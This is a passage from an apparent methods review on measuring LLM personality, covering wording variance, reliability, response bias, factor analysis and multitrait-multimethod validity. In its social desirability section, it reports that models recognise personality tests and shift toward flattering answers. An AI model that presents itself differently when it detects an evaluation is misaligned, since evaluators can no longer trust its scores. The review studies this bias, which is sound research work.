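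One model might score 3 on caution however the question is worded, while another scores 1 with some wordings and 5 with others. Both average 3, but the second might recommend a dose to one patient and first ask about allergies when another patient words the same question differently. A report should therefore give the spread across wordings as well as the average.

Instructions given to a model can also make its scores stable. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), openness scores from models with assigned personas correlated at 0.61 between sessions, roughly ten times the correlation without personas. Conscientiousness scores hardly became more stable. The gain in openness probably reflects how consistently the models followed their persona descriptions.

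All of this assumes that the wordings are equivalent, because different answers aren't errors if the wordings differ in meaning. Messing would count prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring the same. Gupta and colleagues' three prompts fail this test because one lists no options. However, Schwager and colleagues have a good reply to the general worry that differences in meaning explain the different answers. In their data, the changes with the most debatable equivalence (paraphrases of items and personas) had the smallest effects, while changing the option symbols, which carry no meaning, had some of the largest.

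### Thresholds

Researchers have mostly borrowed their reliability thresholds from human testing. Hung applies the conventional thresholds of 0.70 for research and 0.80 for decisions about individual cases. Of the 15 outcomes, only the one about human oversight reached 0.80, and two more reached 0.70. Lin sets no pass mark for models.

A fixed threshold can mislead, because reliability depends on how much the tested models differ. In the worked example, one wording and 30 runs gave a reliability of 0.39. If the variance between models were 0.40 instead of 0.10, the same test with the same errors would reach 0.72 and meet the threshold for research use.

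To choose between models A and B, the hospital's supplier needs the standard error of the gap between their scores. With one wording and 30 runs, the standard error is √[2 × (0.15 + 0.20/30)] = 0.56, so a gap of half a point could easily be noise. With ten wordings and three runs of each, it is 0.21, and the same gap is 2.4 standard errors. A supplier who ignored the effect of wording in the first design would calculate a standard error of 0.12 and be far too confident that the gap was real.

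### A minimum design

A reasonable minimum for a questionnaire is ten wordings, each with the answer options in both orders, and two runs of every combination. That makes 40 fresh conversations per item, or 2,000 per model for a 50-item test. The wordings should vary the task instruction as well as the items, since Schwager and colleagues found that instructions often matter more. Using both orders equally often cancels out a simple preference for early or late options, and at least two runs are needed to separate chance from the effect of wording.

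Testing only a few prompt wordings gives a poor estimate of how much wording affects scores. For a single model, the standard error of the estimated variance across wordings is roughly √[2/(w − 1)] times the variance, where w is the number of wordings. With three wordings, the error is as large as the variance, and with ten it is about half as large. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* also warns that three phrasings give an imprecise estimate.

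Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance comes from. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, while the choice of LLM judge contributed 43.8 per cent. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the questions were the largest source of variance, and asking each one three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design based on the pilot. Neither benchmark uses self-report, so wording may well matter more for a personality questionnaire.

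Once a pilot has supplied the variance components, the number of wordings needed for a target reliability R is

w = R/(1 − R) × (σ²_wording + σ²_residual/n) / σ²_model

With the components from the worked example and two runs per wording, reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes ten wordings, and reaching 0.90 takes 23. Extra runs are worthwhile only because someone has to write each new wording and check that it keeps the meaning. If a new wording costs c times as much as a run, the most efficient number of runs per wording is about √(c × σ²_residual/σ²_wording). In the example, that is four runs when c is 12 and one run when c is about 1.

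## Checking response bias and factor structure

Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to both "I am cautious" and "I am reckless". The most likely explanation is acquiescence, a tendency to agree regardless of an item's content.

Meyer and colleagues separate this tendency from the trait by writing each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the level of the trait, b is the respondent's bias towards high or low numbers, and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Leaving out the noise, the average answer is F = θ + b on forward-keyed items and R = 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed items. It follows that

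θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

| Model | "I am cautious" | "I am reckless" | Trait | Bias | Score from the first item alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Without the reverse-keyed item, A looks as cautious as B and far more cautious than C, although A and C have the same trait estimate. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score equals θ + (1 − 2p)b. A would therefore score 4 on a scale with no reverse-keyed items, 3.6 if a fifth were reverse-keyed, and 3 if half were. Even a score of 3 is poor evidence of moderate caution, because A never distinguished the two statements, so a report should give the bias next to the score.

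Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. Their measure of "agree bias", which equals 2b, averaged close to zero in people but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's value was within the human range, though higher than that of 89 per cent of the people.

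Meyer and colleagues found biases both towards and away from agreement, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Applying the same correction for agreement bias to every model would therefore make some scores less accurate.

### Social desirability

Reverse-keyed items don't expose a model that gives whichever answer looks best, because the equation above counts such answers as trait.

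In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item human Big Five questionnaire. They varied how many items appeared in one prompt and started a new conversation for each batch. When the batch grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, and its scores on the four desirable traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. These shifts averaged 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. When the batch grew from one item to ten, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

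Salecha and colleagues think language models adjust their answers when they detect a personality test. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single question came from a Big Five survey shifted its scores about as much as asking five questions at once. This is better evidence for detection than the effect of a longer prompt alone, which could have other causes, such as a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers.

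Reverse-coding every item cut GPT-4's shift toward desirable trait scores in longer batches from 0.81 to 0.38 points. Acquiescence can't fully explain the shift, because if the model had only agreed more in longer batches, its scores on the desirable traits would have fallen on the reversed version. Some of the reduction may come from the model misreading the reversed items, which contained negations.

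A tester can reduce the problem by asking each item in a separate conversation, but a model may still recognise the desirable answer from a single item. Indirect questions can help. Ye and colleagues cite research in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but expressed them when answering contextual prompts.

### How much bias there is in 56 models

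Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They asked each item in a fresh conversation at temperature 0 and treated each model as one respondent. They used the 300-item Big Five questionnaire and 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which were choices between gambles. A gamble is reverse-keyed if option A is the risky one, because a model that habitually chooses B then looks cautious.

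Comparing each model's average forward-keyed answer with its average reverse-keyed answer helps show why scores differ between models. Under the equation, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so a negative correlation means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. The correlations for the Big Five ran from −0.69 to −0.82 across 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 across the models.

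The share of the differences due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, that gives (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84 per cent in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9 per cent in people. Across the five traits, the share was 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people. Excluding the five models that gave the same number every time lowers the models' range only slightly, to about 78 to 87 per cent.

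Response bias also explains why scales built for people look so reliable when models answer them. The models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, but the average correlation between items fell to about zero on balanced scales. Across 29 measures, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' internal consistency, compared with −0.41 in people. The pattern held when Meyer and colleagues changed the option order, the way they extracted answers or whether earlier items stayed in view.

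The study's title calls apparent profiles "largely a measurement artifact". The evidence for this is strong for the small open-weight models that make up most of the sample, but weaker for proprietary models. Proprietary models had an average absolute bias of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, they were no more biased than the median person. The ten proprietary models are also too few to analyze separately.

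The percentages describe differences between models, not any one model's trait level. If every developer trained its chatbot to be equally agreeable, bias could produce most of the differences even though each chatbot was definitely agreeable. In fact, the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale. Asking one item at a time may have contributed, since Salecha and colleagues also got scores close to the midpoint that way.

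Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items, an easy fix that nobody has tested yet. Reversing it on all of the items didn't help.

### Machine individuality

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences that remain after removing bias. (Wulff is also an author of the 56-model study.) Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or morally charged a word is. With five repetitions, this produced 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff split each rating of word i by model j into

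rating = overall average + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + ε

Here τᵢ is the part of word i's rating that all the models share, βⱼ is model j's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and ιᵢⱼ is the part specific to model j's rating of word i. If one model rates every word half a point higher than the others do, that half point is part of β. If it still rates "surgery" as unusually exciting after that correction, the difference is part of ι.

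These individual reactions accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. In data simulated without such reactions, the share stayed below 0.033 per cent. A model's reactions on 13 scales also predicted its reactions on the fourteenth scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' reactions did.

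This is good evidence that models differ in stable ways that a constant bias can't produce, though other response styles might still contribute to the differences. A model that favours extreme numbers would rate pleasant words higher and unpleasant words lower than other models do, and both effects would appear in the equation as individual reactions. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the reactions persist in context and predict behaviour, so the reactions don't yet qualify as traits in the sense a hospital's supplier needs.

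### Factor analysis in steps

After dealing with response bias, researchers check which items go together. They can do this with exploratory factor analysis, which doesn't require them to specify the groups in advance.

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of items across respondents.
2. Find a small number of factors that could produce those correlations. If two caution items each have a loading of 0.8 on one factor, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If two verbosity items load only on a second, unrelated factor, they should correlate at 0 with the caution items.
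3. Decide how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, the researcher runs the same calculation on random numbers and keeps only factors that explain more than random data would.
4. Rotate the solution, which changes the loadings but not the fit, until each item loads mainly on one factor.
5. Read the items in each group and name the factor. The calculation doesn't supply the name, so this step is a judgement.

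Response bias can produce a factor of its own. If models differ only in their tendency to agree, their raw answers to all items correlate positively. After reverse-scoring, the reverse-keyed items still correlate positively with one another but negatively with the forward-keyed ones. Factor analysis then groups the items by keying instead of content.

### Fit, congruence and invariance

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items load on which factor, and the software estimates how closely that model can reproduce the observed correlations. A statistic called χ² measures the misfit, and df is the number of ways in which the data could have contradicted the model. Two common indices are

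RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where N is the number of respondents and χ²₀ and df₀ come from a baseline model in which no items are related. (A negative difference counts as zero.) Suppose 201 respondents answer 16 items, a one-factor model has χ² = 312 with df = 104, and the baseline has χ²₀ = 2,200 with df₀ = 120. RMSEA is √[208/(104 × 200)] = 0.10 and CFI is 1 − 208/2,080 = 0.90. Both miss the cut-offs that Sühr and colleagues used in 2023, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95.

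To compare factors from two groups, researchers often use Tucker's congruence coefficient. With loadings aᵢ in one group and bᵢ in the other, it is

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

By convention, a Tucker's congruence coefficient (φ) of 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity, and 0.95 or more means the factors are practically the same. These thresholds can make factors look more similar than they are because φ, unlike a correlation, doesn't subtract each group's mean loading. For example, loadings of 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 in one group and 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 in the other give φ = 1.40/1.48 = 0.95, although the items that load highest in one group load lowest in the other.

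A better check is to shuffle the data and see what φ arises by chance. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) recommends this because the conventional cutoffs aren't based on any distribution. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 37 models to answer as real Lithuanian employees. For ten of the models, the congruence between model and human factors on a work engagement questionnaire was no better than with shuffled items.

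Measurement invariance has levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must match in both groups | What the researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | Only the general pattern |
| Metric | Also the size of the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also each item's baseline | Average scores |

Claiming that model A is more cautious than model B requires scalar invariance. If one item's baseline is half a point higher in A's family than in B's, A will score half a point higher on that item even when the two models are equally cautious.

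### Human factor structures in model data

Sühr and colleagues tested the structure of a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, the BFI-2, by having each of three models play 100 personas. The table shows results with earlier items left in the conversation.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three sub-factors per trait | CFI, five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
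| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Every alpha would pass as acceptable, but none of the models' answers fit the human structure. People missed the 0.95 cut-off too, so the important difference is in the third column of figures. Adding the questionnaire's sub-factors improved the fit for people and worsened it for GPT-4. When Sühr and colleagues also added a factor for acquiescence, the fit for people became acceptable or nearly so, while the calculation failed for every model. (The human figure for five traits comes from a different questionnaire.)

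Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, used repeated runs instead of personas. They compared 365 people with about 400 runs of each of three GPT models on the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item test of "dark" traits such as sadism. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which ruled out factor analysis of its data. For GPT-3.5, the confirmatory model returned impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. In the exploratory analysis, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, as one would expect if the runs differed mainly in response bias.

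A researcher who checked only simple trait scores would have missed the problem and might have declared the test valid, because GPT-4's honesty-humility scores correlated negatively with its dark traits, as they do in people.

However, neither design provides much evidence about whether models have traits. Repeated runs come from a single respondent, and the personas in the 2023 study consisted of a few short statements, such as "I love to hike", that contain little information about most of the Big Five. The factor structure found in humans could be missing because the respondents didn't vary enough on those traits.

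*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) raises a different objection, that good fit and invariance are hard to reach even in human data, so their absence in models is uninformative. The human results above give this some support, but they don't explain why fit got worse for GPT-4 where it improved for people.

Richer role-play can restore the human factor pattern. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), newer models answered as real people, using data about them. Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b reached configural invariance with the human sample in several conditions, while Qwen 3.5 Plus often needed items removed first. This shows that the models can reproduce how traits correlate in people, not that they have those traits. Some of the pattern is already in the wording of the items. *semanticfa* (2026) describes software that derives factors from the meaning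 of 50 Big Five items without any respondents, and these factors had an average congruence of 0.74 with human factors.

### No traits, or different ones?

If a study finds no human factor structure in models, the models may have no stable traits, or they may have stable traits that differ from human ones. To tell which, a researcher would need many unrelated models as respondents, balanced items, several formats and records of behaviour. If models have no stable traits, the differences between them should shrink towards zero as the researcher removes bias and averages over more wordings and tasks. If they have different traits, some non-human dimensions should reappear in models, items and tasks that weren't used to find them. Human factors might also appear in behaviour after all, which would mean the questionnaires were at fault.

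Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, come closest to this test. They collected records of 80 models working on 12 kinds of task and calculated 318 features of what the models did and how they wrote. They kept a feature only if it was stable within a task, ranked models similarly across tasks and distinguished between models. The 79 features that passed formed six factors, which they call planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. None correlated significantly with the models' self-reported Big Five scores.

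This is evidence for different traits rather than no traits. But the standards for keeping a feature were lenient, requiring an average correlation of only 0.3 between tasks and 10 per cent of the variance to lie between models. Four of the six factors come from word counts, so they may describe writing style more than disposition.

An experiment can test structure more directly by changing one trait and seeing which others move. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this for 24 traits in three models, using prompts and training. With ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the side effects on other traits correlated at about 0.69 between models, but only at about 0.32 with predictions from human psychology. For instance, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The models therefore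 shared a trait structure that only partly matched that of humans. The structure also depended on the training method, since the side effects of reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning.

Even questionnaire scores share some structure. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, 32 of 45 scores correlated above 0.5 in absolute value with the main component, which was linked to inner life and social desirability. On current evidence, models probably differ in stable ways, but nobody has established which dimensions best describe those differences.

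### Few models, many items

Factor solutions from models are fragile because researchers can write many items but have few models to test. Contreras found five factors using 25 models and 240 items, which form 240 × 239/2 = 28,680 pairs. With 25 independent respondents, two unrelated items will correlate beyond ±0.40 about 5 per cent of the time. Even if none of the items were related, roughly 1,400 pairs would look moderately or strongly related, and factor analysis could build groups from them. With 80 models, the threshold that unrelated pairs exceed 5 per cent of the time would fall to about ±0.22.

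Related models can also distort the factor structure. If six of 25 models come from one developer and share a habit, such as adding disclaimers, all the items that touch on disclaimers will correlate with one another, and a factor may describe that developer's training instead of a trait on which models generally differ. Researchers can refit the analysis leaving out each developer's models in turn, and compare the loadings with those from shuffled data. The strongest check is to fix the factors and then test them on models released afterwards.

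## Comparing traits and methods: convergent and discriminant validity

A factor that reappears in newly released models could still be an artifact of the questionnaire, because every score was collected the same way, by having a model read a statement and pick a number. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed the classic check for this problem. It calls each test a "trait-method unit" because the score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method. To separate the two influences, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix (MTMM) is the table of all the correlations between the resulting scores.

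In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, interview scores for people's attitudes towards their fathers and towards their bosses correlated at 0.64. Alone, that correlation suggests a general attitude towards authority. But the interview scores for attitudes towards bosses correlated at −0.10 with checklist scores for the same attitudes, so at least one of the two methods was not measuring them.

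### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in a matrix.

1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. That correlation is higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. It is also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
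4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, which means that different measures of one trait agree. The other three concern discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits agree less.

Human tests often fail the third criterion. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing this criterion was probably typical of research on individual differences. A language model test that fails it has a problem common in human tests, but that doesn't make its scores any easier to interpret.

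### A worked case with caution and verbosity

Suppose researchers measure caution and verbosity in many chatbots. Each chatbot answers a questionnaire about both traits, and people rate its conversations for both. The correlations below are invented, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Caution, questionnaire | Verbosity, questionnaire | Caution, conversations | Verbosity, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
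| Caution, questionnaire | (0.95) | | | |
| Verbosity, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.95) | | |
| Caution, conversations | **0.15** | 0.10 | (0.60) | |
| Verbosity, conversations | 0.10 | **0.45** | 0.20 | (0.60) |

The bold figures are the same-trait correlations. Caution fails the test because its figure is 0.15, barely above the 0.10 between scores that share neither trait nor method, and lower than both same-method correlations, 0.60 and 0.20. A model's caution score on the questionnaire predicts its verbosity score on the same questionnaire much better than it predicts how cautious people find its conversations.

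Verbosity does better. Its correlation of 0.45 is well above both zero and 0.10, and higher than the 0.20 between the two conversation ratings. But it is lower than the 0.60 between the two questionnaire scores, so it doesn't fully meet the third criterion either. Two scores correlate more strongly when they come from the same questionnaire than when they measure the same trait.

The fourth criterion can't be checked here because there are only two traits. Each part of the matrix therefore has only one or two correlations between different traits, and a pattern needs at least three traits.

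Even if warnings make cautious models wordier, that would not explain the 0.60 correlation between caution and verbosity on the questionnaire, because the two traits correlate at only 0.20 and 0.10 elsewhere in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske estimate a method's contribution from such differences, here 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If the questionnaire affects both scores equally, it accounts for roughly half of their variance. A habit of choosing high numbers could produce this effect.

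The matrix doesn't show which measure of caution is at fault. The models' self-reports may be inaccurate, or the raters may mistake vagueness for caution. A third method would help determine which.

Comparisons within the matrix also assume that the scores are about equally reliable, and these aren't. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without random error:

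corrected r = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

For verbosity, the same-trait correlation rises to 0.45/√(0.95 × 0.60) = 0.60, and the correlation between the questionnaire scores rises to 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. Most of verbosity's shortfall therefore comes from unreliable ratings. The same-trait correlation for caution rises only to 0.20, so caution still fails. Marsh and colleagues (2026) extend Campbell and Fiske's framework to latent correlations, which allow for measurement error in a similar way.

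### What counts as a different method

Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. They describe reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. Most pairs of methods fall between these extremes, so a researcher should ask what the two methods have in common.

| Method compared with an agreement questionnaire | What the two still share |
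|---|---|
| A second agreement questionnaire | Self-description, the answer scale and often similar statements |
| Forced choice | Self-description and often the same statements |
| Scenarios with answer options | The model still claims what it would do, by picking from a list |
| Free text rated by people | Little beyond the model itself, though raters add their own errors |
| Countable text features, such as the number of disclaimers | Little beyond the model itself, though a count covers only part of a trait |
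| Internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text | No written answer, if the researcher identifies the trait without using the questionnaire |

Two questionnaires that ask for agreement ratings are nearly the same method. If a model tends to agree, that tendency affects its scores on both, and the correlation between them resembles a reliability coefficient.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes evaluating language models with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, and counts a direct question, a paraphrase and a translation as three methods. But a paraphrase changes so little that agreement across paraphrases shows reliability more than validity. The paper also says that a model lacks "cross-lingual discriminant validity" if it interprets an idiom correctly in English but fails with the same idiom in Bengali. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is a failure of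 convergent validity, because two measures of the same trait disagree.

Human ratings also have method effects. Campbell and Fiske mention 1920 ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, presumably because raters who admired a teacher rated that teacher highly on everything. In the invented example, having different people rate caution and verbosity would reduce this effect.

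What counts as method also depends on the purpose of the test. A chatbot's tendency to agree is a source of error in a test of caution, but it is the trait being measured in a study of agreement.

### Why an LLM judge may not be independent

Rating thousands of conversations by hand is expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge. Developers usually train the judge and the model it rates on similar text and towards a similar ideal of a helpful assistant. Suppose both have learned to associate long, carefully qualified answers with caution. A model that writes such answers may describe itself as cautious, and the judge may rate it as cautious, even though a doctor finds a dangerous dose that both missed.

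Models from different companies can give very similar ratings. When Okada and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro how socially desirable 100 personality statements were, the two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. Both sets of ratings may accurately reflect what people admire, but their agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. When ratings are this similar, the second model also adds almost no new information.

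Adding judges reduces only the errors that differ between them. If a single judge's errors have a variance of 0.4 and half of that is common to all judges, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.2 + 0.2/5 = 0.24, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.2. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) used several language models as observers of another model. Their ratings matched human judgements better than the model's self-reports did, and pooling the observers' ratings improved reliability up to about five to seven observers. LLM observers can therefore be a useful additional method if people check a sample of their ratings.

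A matrix can reveal only some kinds of overlap between methods. If judges and questionnaires both tend to give high scores on every trait, all the correlations between the two methods rise together, and the same-trait ones won't stand out. If both are based on the same mistaken idea of caution, only the same-trait correlation for caution rises, which looks exactly like validity. Contreras found signs of an overlap between self-reports and LLM judges on one trait, but needed human ratings of the same conversations to detect it.

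### The study of 18 models

The best-known attempt to apply these criteria to language models is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The study tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Six were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other twelve had also been trained to follow instructions.

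Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model two Big Five questionnaires written for humans, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They presented every item separately and took the model's answer from the probabilities of the response options. They also gave the models 11 human tests of related characteristics, such as aggression and creativity.

To get enough variation for correlations, the researchers combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which made 1,250 simulated respondents for each model. The biographies were generic, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", and didn't name personality traits. Every respondent took both questionnaires, and the researchers calculated a separate matrix for each model.

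For convergent validity, they averaged the five correlations between matching traits, such as extraversion on the IPIP-NEO and extraversion on the Big Five Inventory. For discriminant validity, they compared each of these correlations with those between the same IPIP-NEO trait and the other four Big Five Inventory traits, ignoring minus signs. A model passed if the average gap was at least 0.40.

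| Instruction-trained model | Average same-trait correlation | Average gap | Gap of at least 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 | No |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.29 | No |
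| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | No |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 | No |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 | No |

All six base models failed, with average same-trait correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. Among instruction-trained models of the same family, larger ones did better. The second check matters because a model can have high correlations both within and between traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo's same-trait correlations averaged 0.84, but the gap was 0.28, so its correlations between different traits must have averaged about 0.56. Flan-PaLM 540B had the largest gap, and its correlations between different traits still averaged about 0.39.

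The 0.40 rule is also more lenient than Campbell and Fiske's full list of criteria. It compares same-trait correlations only with correlations between different traits across the two questionnaires, which is the second criterion. The third criterion, which verbosity failed in the invented case, requires a comparison with correlations between different traits on the same questionnaire. Since both questionnaires ask for self-description on a five-point scale, the 0.90 is closer to a reliability coefficient than to agreement between independent methods.

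The choice of respondents also limits the result, because they differed partly in the wording they were given. Such differences count as error when someone wants to measure a model's own level of a trait. If one set of answer options made a model seem less neurotic on both questionnaires, the two neuroticism scores would agree for that reason. The matrices therefore show that some models answer two questionnaires consistently under the same prompt, but not whether GPT-4o is more agreeable than Mixtral.

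### Trait words and generated text

Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that they had checked questionnaires only against other questionnaires, so in a second experiment they compared questionnaire scores with text the models wrote. This time the prompts described personality, using 104 trait adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set each trait at one of nine levels. Combined with the 50 biographies, these descriptions gave 2,250 simulated people. Four models answered the IPIP-NEO and wrote social media posts as each person, and a separate program, Apply Magic Sauce, estimated personality from the posts.

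Questionnaire and text scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Comparing a questionnaire with text is a better test than comparing two questionnaires, because the model wrote freely and did not score its own writing.

The main objection is that prompts written in trait words make agreement likely. A model told to be extremely talkative will probably agree that it is talkative and then write sociable posts. Both results follow from the instruction, so they can agree even if the model has no such trait without it. (The objection doesn't apply to the 1,250 respondents in the matrices, whose biographies contained no trait words.)

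A rough calculation suggests that the instruction alone could explain the observed correlation of 0.67 between questionnaire and text scores. The instructed trait level had an average rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.82 with the text scores, depending on the model, and of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire scores for 11 of the 12 models tested that way. If these two correlations were 0.75 and 0.90 and nothing else connected the scores, questionnaire and text would still correlate at 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.68.

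The comparison with people also favors the models, because nobody instructs human participants to be extremely high or low on a trait, and such extremes raise correlations. A stricter test would keep the instructed level fixed and check whether the remaining differences in questionnaire scores still predicted the posts.

The experiment is good evidence that capable models can portray an assigned personality consistently in two formats, but it provides little evidence about how they behave when no personality is assigned.

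### Forced choice against agreement scales

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two formats of one human questionnaire, the 120-item IPIP-NEO. In the first, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated each statement on a seven-point scale. In the second, the models ranked the same statements in blocks of three, from most to least like themselves. The statements in each block covered three different traits and differed by no more than two points in social desirability, which the same six models rated on a ten-point scale. The researchers built five sets of blocks and presented each block in all six possible orders.

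In both formats, the models generally scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and extraversion. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal on the rating scale, but conscientiousness was clearly higher for most models in the rankings. GPT-3.5 Turbo stood out from the other models on the rating scale but was much closer to them in the rankings.

Li and colleagues report higher consistency for forced choice in five of the six models.

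| Model | Consistency, forced choice | Consistency, rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.333 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.784 | 0.853 |

However, the two columns measure different things. The forced-choice index is the share of pairwise comparisons between statements that come out the same way when the order of the block changes. It can't fall below 0.50, and a model that ranked at random would average about 0.66. The rating-scale index is 1 minus one-seventh of the gap between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scores, so a model that always chose the midpoint would score 1, the maximum. GLM-4 9B, which has the best rating-scale index and the worst forced-choice index, may have been giving ratings near the midpoint.

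Llama 3.1 8B's rating-scale figure of 0.333 shows severe response bias, because it means that the model's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scores differed by an average of 4.7 points out of a possible 6. Ranking prevents a model from agreeing with everything, but the rating-scale figures don't show that forced choice measures personality more accurately.

The similar order of traits in the two formats doesn't establish convergent validity either. If developers train every model to present itself as conscientious and calm, all six will have similar profiles in any format. Convergent validity would require the models that score higher on conscientiousness in one format to also score higher in the other. Li and colleagues didn't calculate a multitrait-multimethod matrix, and six models would have been too few for one, because a correlation across six respondents must exceed 0.81 to be significant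 at the 5 per cent level.

### How many models a matrix needs

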